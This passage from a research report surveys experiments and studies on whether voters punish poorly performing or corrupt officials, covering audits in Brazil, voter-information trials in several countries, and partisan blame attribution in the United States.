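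Brollo used the timing of the reports to separate the two explanations. The federal government decided on transfers in December, and because of delays, only municipalities whose reports came out at least 15 months before the election would have felt the cuts by election day. Reports published shortly before the vote hurt corrupt mayors, but this effect faded after about six months. The effect reappeared in the municipalities with the earliest reports, where voters had had time to notice the missing money. In municipalities without local radio, only these early reports hurt the mayor's party.

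This suggests that some voters responded to news of corruption and others to its financial consequences. Both groups punished corrupt mayors, but the second group may have been reacting to worse public works without knowing the cause. The timing evidence is not decisive, because the programme began only in spring 2003 and few audits could have come out 15 months before the October 2004 election. Ferraz and Finan also found no clear difference between the effects of audits released just before the vote and those released earlier.

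Brollo found that voters did not punish corrupt mayors from the president's party. The government restored transfers to these mayors' municipalities sooner, and it gave more money to municipalities where the party's mayors had clean audit reports.

### Mayors feared prosecutors more than voters

The CGU's lottery ran for years and drew some municipalities more than once, so Avis and colleagues could test whether an audit reduced later corruption. Using audits from 2006 to 2013, they found about 8% less corruption in municipalities with a previous audit than in those being audited for the first time. Administrative mistakes, such as incomplete paperwork, did not clearly decline.

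Mayors also seem to have learned from audits elsewhere. Avis and colleagues found that each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with AM radio and 10.4% in places with local television. They found no such effect in places without local media. So radio may have improved government partly by warning mayors, whether or not it changed votes.

The audits deterred corruption mainly through the threat of legal penalties. An audit made it 20% more likely that police would later crack down on corruption in the municipality or that its mayor would be convicted of misconduct. Using a mathematical model of mayors' and voters' choices, Avis and colleagues attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal penalties, 28% to fear of losing votes, and less than 1% to voters choosing better mayors. In the model, an audit raised the chance that voters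 learned of a mayor's corruption from about 1.5% to only about 10%.

These shares depend on the model's assumptions, and the tiny contribution from selection partly reflects who was in the sample. Only 30% of the mayors were in a second term, and only a tenth of those had faced an audit in their first. For this group, better selection reduced corruption by 2.4%. Simpler comparisons that do not rely on the model also pointed to legal penalties, but were too imprecise to rule out a larger role for selection.

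The threat of losing an election may matter less when prosecution is likely. Ferraz and Finan reported in 2011 that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than those in their final term. Dahis and colleagues found a smaller gap over a longer period, 2003 to 2015, and it was statistically clear on only one of their three measures of corruption. The gap was visible in 2003 and 2004, disappeared from 2005 to 2012, and returned from 2013. Dahis and colleagues suggest that prosecution partly explains this pattern. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face charges than those elected in 2000, whether or not they could run again, and the risk fell sharply for those elected in 2012.

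## Six coordinated trials of voter information campaigns

Brazil's audits seem to have changed elections most where a local radio station could broadcast the findings. Civic groups and aid donors often use a cheaper method, giving voters facts about politicians individually by leaflet or text message. AI assistants also reach people individually, but only when asked. Earlier experiments with voter information campaigns had produced mixed results, which were hard to compare because each team tested its own message. Studies that found an effect were also more likely to be published.

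To get a clearer answer, seven research teams agreed to run similar randomised trials and analyse the results together. They called the project Metaketa I, after a Basque word for accumulation. Before the trials began, the teams registered a joint plan that fixed their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019, *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*). They also committed to publishing all the results together, whatever they were.

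Six of the seven trials went ahead, in five countries.

| Trial | What voters learned about | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Benin | How active their deputy was in the National Assembly | The assembly's official reports |
| Brazil | Irregularities in municipal spending | Audits |
| Burkina Faso | The quality of municipal services | The researchers' own survey |
| Mexico | Misuse of municipal funds | Audits |
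| Uganda 1 | Candidates' policy positions and experience | Experts' assessments |
| Uganda 2 | Irregularities in district budgets | Audits |

In each trial, the team picked voters at random and gave them this information privately, by leaflet, text message or video, in the two months before an election. The information was about a particular incumbent or party and included a comparison with other politicians. After the election, the teams asked these voters, and others who had received nothing, how they had voted. The pooled data contain 24,007 observations.

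In the seventh trial, researchers planned to tell voters in the Indian state of Bihar about politicians' criminal records, but they abandoned it after a backlash from local politicians. If the politicians objected because they expected the information to cost them votes, the project lost the trial most likely to show an effect. Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Meta-Analysis* that good news would have had to raise support for incumbents in India by at least 17 percentage points, far more than in any of the other six trials, to have a statistically significant effect across all seven.

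### Good news and bad news

The same fact can raise one voter's opinion of a politician and lower another's, depending on what each expected. In Brazil, Ferraz and Finan had to infer voters' expectations from the election results. Most of the Metaketa teams measured these expectations directly by asking voters about the incumbent's performance before giving them any information.

In Benin, for example, the team asked voters to compare their deputy's activity in parliamentary sessions with that of other deputies, on a four-point scale from "much less" to "much more". Voters in the treatment group then learned the true answer on the same scale. If it was "a little more", this was good news for a voter who had guessed "much less" and bad news for one who had guessed "much more". When a voter had guessed correctly, the teams counted the information as good news if the politician performed above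 the median and as bad news otherwise. The Mexican team could not afford a survey before the election, so its trial used only the median.

Voters' prior beliefs were almost unrelated to how politicians had performed, so most voters had something to learn. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

### No clear effect on votes

The teams expected good news to increase support for incumbents and bad news to reduce it, but neither had a clear effect. Dunning and colleagues estimated that good news raised the share of people voting for the incumbent by 0.62 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.95 to 3.19) and that bad news raised it by 0.36 points (−2.80 to 3.51). The effect was no larger when the information differed more from what voters had believed, and none of the six trials showed a clear effect on its own.

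The result holds across different ways of analysing the data. The researchers tried 18,886 combinations of defensible choices, such as which candidates to include and how to weight the trials, and fewer than 1% produced a statistically significant effect on votes. There was slightly stronger evidence that bad news raised turnout, by about 2 percentage points, but this too could easily be chance.

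The pooled analysis had an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the information changed the votes of about 5 people in every 100. Smaller effects could still matter in a close race. Ferraz and Finan estimated that each violation cut a Brazilian mayor's margin of victory by 3.4 points, which takes only 1.7 voters in every 100 switching from the mayor to the main challenger. The Metaketa trials rule out large effects of this kind of campaign, but they could easily have missed a change this small.

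The trials also relied on people's own reports of how they voted. Dunning and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to have hidden an effect, since people who had just received good news about an incumbent would, if anything, exaggerate their support. But people who misremember how they voted or misunderstand the question add errors that make a real effect look smaller. In Mexico, the survey's secret-ballot procedure confused many voters, and the researchers put more trust in the official returns. These showed that the leaflets raised the incumbent party's vote, but by less where the audits had found more misuse of funds.

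### Did voters forget the message or disbelieve it?

Many voters did not take the information in. Bhandari, Larreguy and Marshall (2020) point out in *Able and Mostly Willing* that people in the Metaketa treatment groups were on average only 7 percentage points more likely than those in the control groups to recall what the information was about. This may help explain why the trials found no effect. If only 7 extra people in every 100 remembered the message, most of them would have had to change their vote for the trials to have a good chance of detecting an effect, unless people also acted on information they later forgot.

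Bhandari and colleagues ran a separate trial in Senegal that largely avoided this problem. Before the 2017 parliamentary election, interviewers visited voters aged 20 to 38 in 450 villages. In most of the villages, they gave people a leaflet about their deputy and spent several minutes explaining it in the local language. The share of people who knew how many local projects their area had received rose from 8% to about 80%. A month later, nearly everyone remembered the leaflet, and most remembered what kind of information it contained.

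Most deputies had done better than these voters expected, and voters' opinions of them rose by roughly a third of a standard deviation. About half of this improvement remained a month later. Immediately after reading about the deputy's record, people were 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the deputy. But when the interviewers called back after the election, they found no effect on how people had voted on average, even though people had remembered the information and believed it.

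In the Metaketa trials, by contrast, the information did not even change what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort. Distrust of the source does not seem to explain this. Dunning and colleagues found no sign that voters who considered the source credible changed their opinions more than other voters did, although the registered plan did not include this comparison. The effect on votes also did not depend on whether the voter and the politician shared a party or an ethnic group.

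### Facts that voters cared about

Voters may also have learned things that didn't matter to them. In the Senegal trial, 46% of participants said the most important thing in choosing a deputy was the ability to bring projects and money to the area, while only 8% said it was the ability to change national laws and budgets. The leaflets covered both kinds of work, and opinions of deputies rose mainly where the figures for local projects and government transfers were good. Committee work and speeches in debates made little difference and sometimes counted against a deputy.

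Some villages received only the current deputy's record, while others could compare it with the previous deputy's record for the same area. The comparison lets voters allow for conditions that every deputy from that area faces, such as its remoteness. It improved opinions of current deputies further, since most had outperformed their predecessors. Explaining what deputies are supposed to do had no consistent effect.

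Bhandari and colleagues found some evidence that local results also affected votes. People who had voted in the previous parliamentary election responded more than the sample as a whole. In official returns, the leaflets raised a deputy's vote share by about 3 points more for each standard deviation of better local performance. But the trial covered only five of Senegal's 45 departments, so this estimate comes from comparing just five local records. It also provides little evidence about whether voters punish poor performance, because most of the deputies had done well.

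A much larger trial in Chile gave voters news that was often bad. Chilean mayors run the local public schools, and people rank education among a mayor's most important tasks. Most parents have heard of the national school tests but do not know how their own child's school did. Before the 2016 mayoral elections, Cox, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Punishing mayors who fail the test*, sent 128,033 letters about the test results to everyone registered at 400 randomly chosen polling stations. Another 21,987 stations in the same 59 municipalities were the control group.

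Each letter gave the schools' test scores, adjusted for social conditions such as poverty, and the change in scores since the previous mayoral term. Letters to half of the stations compared these figures with the average for similar municipalities, and letters to the other half compared them with the best.

On average, the letters had no effect on turnout or on votes for the mayor. Their effect depended on the score, and only when people could compare it with the average. For every 10 points lower the adjusted score was, the letters reduced turnout by about 1.0 percentage point and the mayor's support by 0.95 points, both as shares of registered voters. Only about 30% of registered voters took part, so the mayor's share of the votes cast fell by roughly 1.6 points. The main challenger gained nothing, and people who would have voted for the mayor seem to have stayed at home.

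Voters did not respond to changes in scores, or to comparisons with the best municipality, which make almost any mayor look bad. Poor scores seemed to affect voters more than good ones. The reaction was strongest where parents had thought well of their local schools and the letters contained bad news.

These results call for caution because the polling stations that received the comparison with the average happened to differ from the others beforehand. In municipalities with high scores, they had lower turnout and less support for the mayor in 2012, four years before the letters went out. Cox and colleagues therefore studied how voting changed between 2012 and 2016. But the estimated effect is less than half the size of the 2012 gap and runs in the opposite direction, so it could partly reflect the gap closing on its own. However, they show that the gap did not shrink between the 2012 election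 and the presidential election a year later. The result is also more credible because letters with the same scores but the stricter comparison had no effect, whereas most other differences between municipalities would have affected both groups.

### Knowing whom to blame

Chilean voters already knew that mayors ran the schools, and the letters began by reminding them of this. Blame is harder to assign in Uganda, where district councils, sub-county councils and national civil servants share responsibility for local services. Voters who learn that their local clinic is worse than others nearby may not know whose fault it is.

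One part of the second Ugandan trial tested personalised text messages, a simple forerunner of the tailored answers that AI assistants can give. The researchers asked about 16,000 people which local service mattered most to their vote: roads, water, clinics or primary schools. Half of them then received messages, in their own language and addressed to them by name, comparing that service in their village with the rest of the district. The messages also explained which council was responsible.

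People's beliefs about the service became more accurate, at least until the first of two local elections, but their opinions of the officials and their votes did not change. This is consistent with weak attribution, since voters may have learned about the clinic without connecting it to anyone on the ballot. But people whose chosen service was the job of a single council responded no more than those whose service was a shared responsibility. Naming the responsible office in a few text messages was not enough to make voters connect the service to the officials.

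In the same trial, the researchers found that messages about budget irregularities affected votes for district councillors but not for the better-known district chairs, about whom voters may already have known more. These messages are sometimes cited as a success, but Dunning and colleagues show that the result for councillors depends on several choices the team had not registered in advance, including excluding places where the incumbent had switched parties.

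### Telling voters one at a time

A voter who reads a leaflet at home does not know whether anyone else has seen it. This matters if voting against an incumbent is worthwhile only when others do the same. Three of the Metaketa teams therefore also gave the information to some voters in public. Together, these trials showed a large increase in support for incumbents after good news, though most of it came from a single trial. They showed no clear loss of support after bad news. In Mexico, the team announced the leaflets by loudspeaker in some places so that residents would know their neighbours had received them too, but this made no clear difference.

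The trial in Benin, where researchers tested a chatbot with voters in 2026, examined the problem more closely. *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium* (Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2017) explains that politicians there can see how each village voted, and often give gifts and money to villages that voted for them and neglect those that did not. A village that switches from the likely winner to a more diligent deputy may suffer for it unless other villages do the same.

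Before the 2015 election, the researchers showed villagers a video about their deputy's attendance, questions and committee work. They varied three things at random:

- **Spread.** In 15 of the 30 communes (local districts) in the trial, 12 villages saw the video. In the other 15, only one village did. Viewers knew how widely it was being shown.
- **Civic message.** Some videos began by explaining why a deputy's work in parliament affects people's lives, with examples such as an anti-corruption law and a health insurance plan that never came to a vote.
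- **Setting.** Some people watched on a smartphone at home and others at a public screening.

Deputies with good records gained 4.3 percentage points in official returns (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 8) where the researchers showed the video widely and included the civic message. Without the civic message, they gained nothing. When only one village saw the video, good deputies lost about 14 points in that village, even though the villagers had also heard the civic message. The video had no clear effect overall for deputies with poor records. The very worst seemed to lose votes where the video was shown widely with the civic message, but the evidence is weak.

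The 14-point loss is puzzling because fear of acting alone could explain why villagers ignored the video, but not why they turned against a hard-working deputy. Adida and colleagues suggest that voters took diligence in parliament as a sign that the deputy was spending less time bringing money home. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, although interviews and survey answers fit it. The estimate also comes from very few places, since just 15 villages were the only one in their commune to see the video, and not all of them had a good deputy.

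Public screenings worked no better than private viewings. Adida and colleagues think this is because news spreads quickly within villages. In villages with private viewings, people who had not seen the video gave much the same answers about their deputy as those who had. This could mean that the news had spread, or that the video had changed nobody's mind.

Even the wide version of the Benin campaign directly reached only about 4.5% of voters, by one estimate. *Mass Political Information on Social Media* (Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of reach on a far larger scale in Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. Borde Político, a Mexican transparency group working with the researchers, bought 26-second Facebook video ads about irregularities that federal auditors had found in municipal spending. The ads ran in the last week of the campaign.

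The researchers divided each of 128 municipalities into areas of similar size. For each municipality, they chose at random whether to aim the advertisements at none of the voters, 20% of them or 80%. They could then compare people who were equally likely to see the advertisements but whose neighbours differed in how likely they were to see them.

Parties in the better half of the sample, with few or no irregularities, gained much more where the campaign covered more of the municipality. In the areas that Borde Político targeted, their vote share rose by 7 to 8 percentage points where the campaign covered 80% of the municipality, and by 2 to 3 points where it covered 20%. In the 80% municipalities, their vote share rose almost as much in the areas that the campaign left out.

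Viewers of the advertisements cannot account for all of this effect. Only about 15% of adults in the targeted areas watched even three seconds of one, so nearly half of those viewers would have had to switch sides to produce it. Enríquez and colleagues think that people talked about the news or coordinated their votes. The effects were larger in municipalities where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends, and there was no sign that politicians or the press had reacted to the campaign. But a wide campaign gives people both more chances to hear the news from a neighbour and more reason to think others know it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of common knowledge from that of ordinary word of mouth.

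Parties with worse records did not clearly lose votes. The campaign still made the performance slope steeper, because clean parties gained votes. Enríquez and colleagues offer several possible reasons why voters did not clearly punish the other parties. The auditors found less wrongdoing than usual that year, and voters may already have known about the worst cases. Many voters willing to leave an incumbent party may also have already chosen MORENA, the new party that swept the 2018 elections.

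## Hurricane Katrina and Boston's trains: knowing which official is responsible

Voters can know about a failure and still blame the wrong official. In Uganda, text messages that named the council in charge of a poor service did not change how people voted. Two American survey experiments, one about Hurricane Katrina and one about Boston's public transport, suggest that such information can sometimes have an effect.

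### Party labels and job titles

When Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, the president was a Republican, while the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans were Democrats. Officials at all three levels tried to blame the other levels for the poor response, as Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues (2008) describe in *Shifting the Blame*. National politicians' attempts to shift blame influenced Republicans most.

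Malhotra and Kuo (2006), in *Assigning Blame*, studied what people rely on to decide which officials to blame in a dispute like this. In May 2006, a survey firm asked 397 American adults online to rank seven officials by how much blame they deserved for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans. The sample was national because people across the country had formed opinions of the officials. Some people saw the officials' parties, some their job titles, some both and some neither.

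Party labels led people to blame officials from the other party. Job titles led them to make more principled judgments, based on what each official was supposed to do. When people saw both, the titles weakened the influence of the party labels. The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (2011), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that Malhotra and Kuo's party labels affected blame in only five of 14 cases. But only about 100 people saw each version, so the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

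People can't learn what the governor did during the flood from the title "governor of Louisiana." So if titles alone improved people's judgments, many people must already have had some idea of what these offices do and needed only a reminder of who held them. People may not have that knowledge of less familiar offices, such as a district council or a transport board.

In a later experiment, reported in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution* (2015), Healy, Kuo and Malhotra asked a national sample how much blame government appointees deserved for the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. They chose officials whom presidents of both parties had nominated at different times, so they could link the same person to either party. Partisan bias was strongest for the officials whose jobs were most relevant to the attacks. Telling voters who had the relevant job may therefore direct their attention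 to the right person but also make their judgment of that person more partisan. Partisans can also use divided responsibility as an excuse. BYU News reported research by the political scientist Adam Brown showing that some voters forgive their governor for a weak economy when the other party holds the White House.

### Legal duty, cause and control

People can mean different things when they call an official responsible. Legal responsibility means that the law assigns the official the task. Causal contribution is how much the official's actions or neglect contributed to the outcome. Practical control means that the official could have prevented the outcome with the powers, money and staff available.

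Suppose that the town owns the collapsed bridge from the start of this report, so the law makes the mayor responsible for its upkeep. Her predecessor skipped ten years of repairs, and the supports rusted through. Only the regional government could close the road or pay for new supports. The mayor had been asking it to do both since her first month in office, and it had refused. She is legally responsible, but her predecessor did most to cause the collapse, and the region had the power to prevent it.

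Voters deciding whether to keep this mayor should care most about practical control. No mayor with the same powers could have done much better, so the collapse was not a failure on her part. But legal responsibility is usually the easiest to look up. Finding out who caused the collapse, or who could have stopped it, may take an investigation.

### Late trains in Boston

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) serves Boston and 175 other cities and towns. The state governor and transport secretary appoint its general manager. Local governments provide some of its funding and oversight, the federal government pays part of its running and equipment costs, and a private company operates the commuter trains. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Has the T hit bottom* (2022), de Benedictis-Kessner said people often blamed the wrong officials for the system's problems.

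De Benedictis-Kessner (2018), in *How Attribution Inhibits Accountability*, tested whether riders connected the delays they experienced with their opinion of government. The 2025 book manuscript on city elections describes the study in more detail. Subway riders gave their fare card numbers, which de Benedictis-Kessner used to find when they entered a station and when their train came. Any waiting or travelling time beyond the schedule counted as a delay. Commuter-train riders reported which train they took, and de Benedictis-Kessner got its actual running times from the MBTA's records.

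This method avoids a common problem with surveys, in which people who dislike the government may also remember its services as worse than they were. Delays are also largely a matter of luck, since riders can hardly choose to be on a train that breaks down. But older riders and Republicans had somewhat longer delays, so de Benedictis-Kessner also compared riders after adjusting for their characteristics.

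The first survey, of 934 riders, took place in March 2015, after more than 100 inches of snow had fallen in five weeks and the whole system had shut down several times. Riders rated their satisfaction with the MBTA on a seven-point scale and their approval of the job their own city's mayor was doing on a five-point scale.

Riders with longer delays were less satisfied with the service but thought no worse of their mayor. The second finding is less certain because De Benedictis-Kessner could match delays to opinions of the mayor for only 197 riders, too few to rule out an effect on approval almost as large as the effect on satisfaction.

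From July to September, another 1,082 survey responses included an experiment in which riders read several paragraphs of facts taken from press releases and news articles. One version explained how local governments help fund and control the MBTA, and the other explained how weather affects public transport.

Delays again made no difference to approval of the mayor among riders who read about the weather, but longer delays went with lower approval among those who read about local government. De Benedictis-Kessner estimates that a delay of 6.3 minutes, compared with none, reduced this second group's approval by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a little over a quarter of the distance between "somewhat approve" and "strongly approve". The average delay was about 2 minutes.

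Reading about local government made riders' approval of their mayors depend more on the service they had received. It did not make riders more critical of mayors in general, since those whose trains had run on time approved of their mayors about equally whichever version they had read. Accountability requires approval to depend on performance, and a message that made everyone angrier at the mayor would not have achieved that.

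The evidence is only suggestive. Only 275 responses had all the necessary data, and a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Riders also gave their opinions in the same survey where they read the information, and no election was under way, while the Ugandan voters had to remember what they had read until they voted. The Ugandan voters also read about how their services compared with those elsewhere in the district, whereas the Boston riders had waited for the trains themselves.

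It is also unclear whether riders learned to blame the right person. Local governments helped fund and oversee the MBTA, but a mayor had little practical control over whether a particular train ran on time. The governor, who helped choose the general manager, had more. Years later, Boston's mayor, Michelle Wu, was still asking for a seat on the MBTA's board. The experiment suggests that a few paragraphs can lead people to connect a service with an official, and this might happen even if the paragraphs named the wrong official. An AI assistant that explains who runs the trains could therefore help voters or mislead them.

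### Where several governments share a job

Even someone who makes an effort can find it hard to learn who is responsible for a problem. In the summer of 2017, a woman named Cecilia reported a broken streetlight on a riverside path in Cambridge, next to Boston. The city told her the path belonged to a state agency. The agency said the electricity company owned some of the lights, and the company told her the city was responsible for fixing this one. The light was still broken more than two months later.

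De Benedictis-Kessner tells this story in the manuscript and then tests whether such overlaps weaken accountability in elections across the country. One test compares cities with one law enforcement agency to cities with several, and another compares cities with one school district to cities with more. Arlington, Texas, overlaps with five school districts and Phoenix with 30, so a voter in either city who hears about poor test results may not know which schools they concern or whom to blame.

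The table gives the estimated change in an incumbent's share of the vote, in percentage points.

| Incumbent and change in performance | One agency, district or city | Several |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor: one more crime per 100 residents | −2.9 | +1.2 |
| Mayor: 1 point more pupils proficient in maths and reading | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| School board member: 1 point more pupils proficient | +2.2 | −0.4 |

The crime result is the most convincing. Across all cities, crime had no clear effect on mayors' vote shares, but in cities with a single agency, mayors lost votes when crime rose. The difference between these cities and the others is unlikely to be due to chance. Crime had no clear effect on city councillors' vote shares in either group.

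It is less certain that confusion explains the difference. Houston has 14 law enforcement agencies and Memphis has seven, including several university police forces. Campus police seem unlikely to make many residents forget that the city runs the main force. The number of agencies may instead reflect a city's size or some other feature that affects how people vote. That number rarely changes, so de Benedictis-Kessner could not compare a city before and after it gained an agency.

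The school results are weaker. De Benedictis-Kessner concludes that voters hold mayors accountable for schools where there is only one district, but the estimates for mayors are too imprecise to support this. The large effect for school board members comes from only 65 observations. With all school districts combined, the estimate was positive when he compared districts only within the same state and slightly negative when he didn't.

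The lack of a relationship between test scores and votes for mayor might even be a good sign in this case. Few American mayors run the schools directly, so voters who ignore test scores may understand who is responsible.

### Why officials may prefer confusion

Officials have little reason to clarify who is responsible for what if they think the confusion protects them. De Benedictis-Kessner surveyed 81 state and local government leaders who were taking a course at Harvard. Most believed the public knew little or nothing about their responsibilities.

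The leaders also read about an invented mayor whose residents wanted better roads. In some versions the mayor gave the roads more money, and in others he refused. Some versions made it clear that he appointed the people in charge of roads, while others left this out. The leaders then predicted how his decision would affect his chances of re-election, on a scale from −100 (very negative) to +100 (very positive).

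They expected him to lose 37 points for refusing if his responsibility was clear, but only 20 if it was not. If he spent the money, they expected him to gain about as much either way, 32 points with clear responsibility and 39 without. In their view, confusion about who is responsible reduces the blame a politician gets for an unpopular decision but not the credit for a popular one. These are the predictions of a small group, about 20 people per version, and voters might react differently.

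Politicians can also distance themselves from a service by hiring a private company to run it. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues tested whether this reduces the blame politicians receive. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in a place called Normaltown and showed them photographs of badly damaged streets, which people rated 9 out of 100 on average. Each participant then read one of four statements about who managed street maintenance and rated how much local politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

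People who learned nothing about the management gave the politicians an average blame score of 75. The score was 81 when politicians managed the work from day to day, 78 when a private company did, and 76 when a unit inside the local government did. The only two statistically clear differences were that politicians received more blame when they managed the work themselves than when the local government unit did, or when people had no information.

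James and colleagues conclude that politicians can reduce blame by delegating to public managers but not by contracting out. Their evidence for this difference is weak, because the scores for the company and the in-house unit did not clearly differ. A safer conclusion is that politicians who present themselves as hands-on managers will take more of the blame if the service fails. Few seem to take this risk. Of 20 English local government websites James and colleagues checked, 16 described an in-house unit managing the streets and only one described politicians doing so.

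Participants placed considerable blame on politicians whichever of the four statements they were given. They all knew that local politicians funded the service, which may have limited how much any management arrangement could shield those politicians from blame. A contract can give a company practical control of the work while the government remains legally liable and voters still blame the people they elected.

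Dodging blame can also backfire. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, Miller and Reeves ran survey experiments about crises and found that people saw leaders who accepted blame as more honest and better at leading.

### Blaming opponents on Twitter

Politicians also tell voters directly whom to hold responsible. In *Blameocracy*, Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2026) measured how often members of the US Congress did this in 4.2 million tweets from 2012 to 2023. They trained a language model to pick out tweets that linked something a political actor had done, or might do, to a good or bad outcome. For example, a tweet saying that a party's tax law had raised prices would count as blame, but an insult alone would not.

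Blame made up 16% of the posts and claims of credit another 20%. Together they grew from about a fifth of posts at the start of the period to nearly half by the end.

Politicians seem to raise more from small donors by assigning blame than by assigning credit. Bilotta and colleagues compared donations to the same politician from counties with different levels of Twitter use, which varied partly because of how the platform first spread after a 2007 festival. In a county with average Twitter use, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a politician's posts that assigned blame raised income from small donations by about 2.6% that month. The same increase in posts that assigned credit raised it by about 0.5% and, unlike blame, did not bring in new donors.

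They found a similar pattern in 92,211 survey responses from before the 2020 House elections. Support for a representative rose by 1 percentage point in the week after days on which all of their posts assigned blame, but the gain faded within two weeks. The rise was 1.4 points among people who got political news from social media. After days on which all posts assigned credit, the estimated rise was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Negative posts that did not link anyone to an outcome brought no comparable gain, so the effect of blame does not seem to come from negativity alone.

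These results concern support for the politician who does the blaming. They do not show that voters changed their minds about who was responsible, since supporters may just enjoy seeing their representative attack the other side. Donors with extreme views gave more in response to blame, while moderate donors gave less.

If voters take these claims at face value, they will often get a simplified account. Bilotta and colleagues used an AI-assisted procedure to compare posts about the economy with standard economic reasoning. Roughly 90% of the causal claims needed a qualification that the post left out, such as another cause of the same outcome, though few were flatly unsupported. Claims that assigned blame needed qualifying more often than claims that gave credit, and posts that assigned blame got nearly four times as many retweets as other posts.

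## The COVID-19 pandemic: accepting the same facts and blaming different people

Voters who disagree about blame may be repeating what politicians on their own side say. But supporters of different parties can also reach opposite conclusions from the same facts when no politician is telling them whom to blame. Graham and Singh (2023), in *Appendix to An Outbreak of Selective Attribution*, give detailed evidence of this from the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers call this tendency selective attribution, meaning that people credit their own party more than its opponents for good outcomes and blame it less for bad ones.

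From 8 March to 12 April 2020, Graham and Singh surveyed about 600 Americans each Sunday. Confirmed US deaths rose from 22 to almost 25,000 over those weeks, and Democrats and Republicans both noticed. In the last survey, the median Democrat guessed 19,000 deaths and the median Republican guessed 20,000. Republicans saw less of a threat throughout, but their sense of it grew about as much as Democrats' did. Yet on a 100-point scale, Democrats' blame of President Trump rose from 48 to 71, while Republicans' rose only from 17 to 24.

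### The same news, opposite conclusions

Politicians were arguing about the pandemic during those weeks, so people may have taken their opinions from party leaders. To isolate the effect of the news, Graham and Singh ran three experiments in which people read short factual texts about matters such as cases, deaths and testing. They randomly assigned people to read either encouraging or discouraging texts. In May 2020, some people read that the US had tested about 9 million people, more than any other country, while others read that it had tested less than 3% of its population. The texts did not mention the president.

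Participants then rated how well the country was handling the pandemic and how responsible the president was for its performance. The second question covers credit as well as blame. Graham and Singh recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The samples had 1,059 people in May 2020, 2,504 shortly before the November 2020 election and 4,484 in December 2021, when Joe Biden was president.

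The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after good news than after bad news, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Experiment | Country's performance: Democrats | Country's performance: Republicans | President's responsibility: Democrats | President's responsibility: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 (Trump) | +17.3 | +16.3 | −7.0 | +6.0 |
| October 2020 (Trump) | +16.5 | +17.5 | −5.9 | +9.9 |
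| December 2021 (Biden) | +13.8 | +12.8 | +2.7 | −4.0 |

Republicans and Democrats changed their views of the pandemic by about the same amount. Under Trump, good news made Republicans hold the president more responsible and Democrats hold him less responsible. Under Biden, the effects on the two parties were reversed. The difference between the parties on responsibility was statistically significant in all three experiments.

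That difference was 13 to 16 points under Trump but only 7 under Biden. Graham and Singh think this is because people had already heard so much about the pandemic by late 2021 that the texts changed their view of it less. This can explain only part of the drop, because the texts' effect on views of the pandemic fell by about a fifth, while their effect on responsibility fell by more than half. The parties also disagreed less about Biden's competence, with average ratings 29 points apart, compared with 54 for Trump.

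The news had little effect on voting. In the October 2020 experiment, good news raised support for Trump by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Few partisans were likely to change sides so close to the election, and Graham and Singh had left out independents, whom they expected the texts to sway most. Still, the performance slope was close to zero even among people whose view of the country's performance had clearly changed.

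### Credit and blame for the economy

People respond to economic news in the same way. *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) summarises four experiments in the United States and Denmark that gave people good or bad news about economic growth. Government and opposition supporters changed their view of the economy in the same way, but they credited their own party for success and blamed others for failure.

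Bisgaard also gave people credible arguments about why the incumbent was or was not responsible. These did little to reduce the partisan difference, because people found the same argument more or less persuasive depending on whether the economic news was good or bad. When he asked open questions that did not mention the government, people came up with suitable arguments on their own.

Bisgaard (2016) argued in *Perceiving the Unobservable* that opposing partisans may agree about how the economy is changing but disagree about who is responsible. Parallel shifts in their views of the economy, which researchers had often taken as a good sign, therefore do not show that they are learning without bias. In Britain during the recession of 2007 to 2009, nearly everyone recognised that the economy was getting worse, but supporters of the governing Labour party held the government less responsible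 than its opponents did.

Partisans sometimes disagree about the facts, too. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* said Democrats became much gloomier about the economy after Trump's victory and Republicans much more cheerful. Paying people for correct answers about economic statistics shrinks such gaps, so surveys may exaggerate them. Disagreements about facts and about blame could both make votes depend less on how well a government performs. According to the Niskanen Center's *Will a Good Economy Save Trump*, the researcher Sean Freeder found that real economic performance has mattered less for American presidents since the 1980s, because people misperceive the economy and give credit and blame selectively.

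### Mask rules and three levels of government

A federal system gives voters more officials to choose from when they want to blame the other party. Trump issued no national mask order and left the decision to the states. By January 2021, 37 states had mask mandates and the other 13 had left the matter to mayors. That month, Jin, Cloudt and colleagues surveyed more than 800 adults in 48 states about mask rules and restrictions on businesses for *The Policy Blame Game* (2022). They asked what the local rules were, what they should be, and how responsible the mayor, the governor and the president were for them.

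People who were happy with the local rules held mayors of both parties about equally responsible. The more people disliked the rules, the more they blamed a mayor from the other party and the less they blamed one from their own. They treated governors in much the same way. Democrats who most disliked their local mask policy rated Trump three points more responsible, on a five-point scale, than Democrats who were satisfied with theirs. Republicans seldom held him responsible, whatever they thought of the rules.

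The people who blamed governors and the president selectively were mainly those who felt much warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Roughly a quarter of people had weaker feelings, and they did not blame selectively. For mayors, the strength of these feelings made no difference, perhaps because people see mayors as less partisan. About 27% of respondents did not know their mayor's party, while 6% did not know their governor's.

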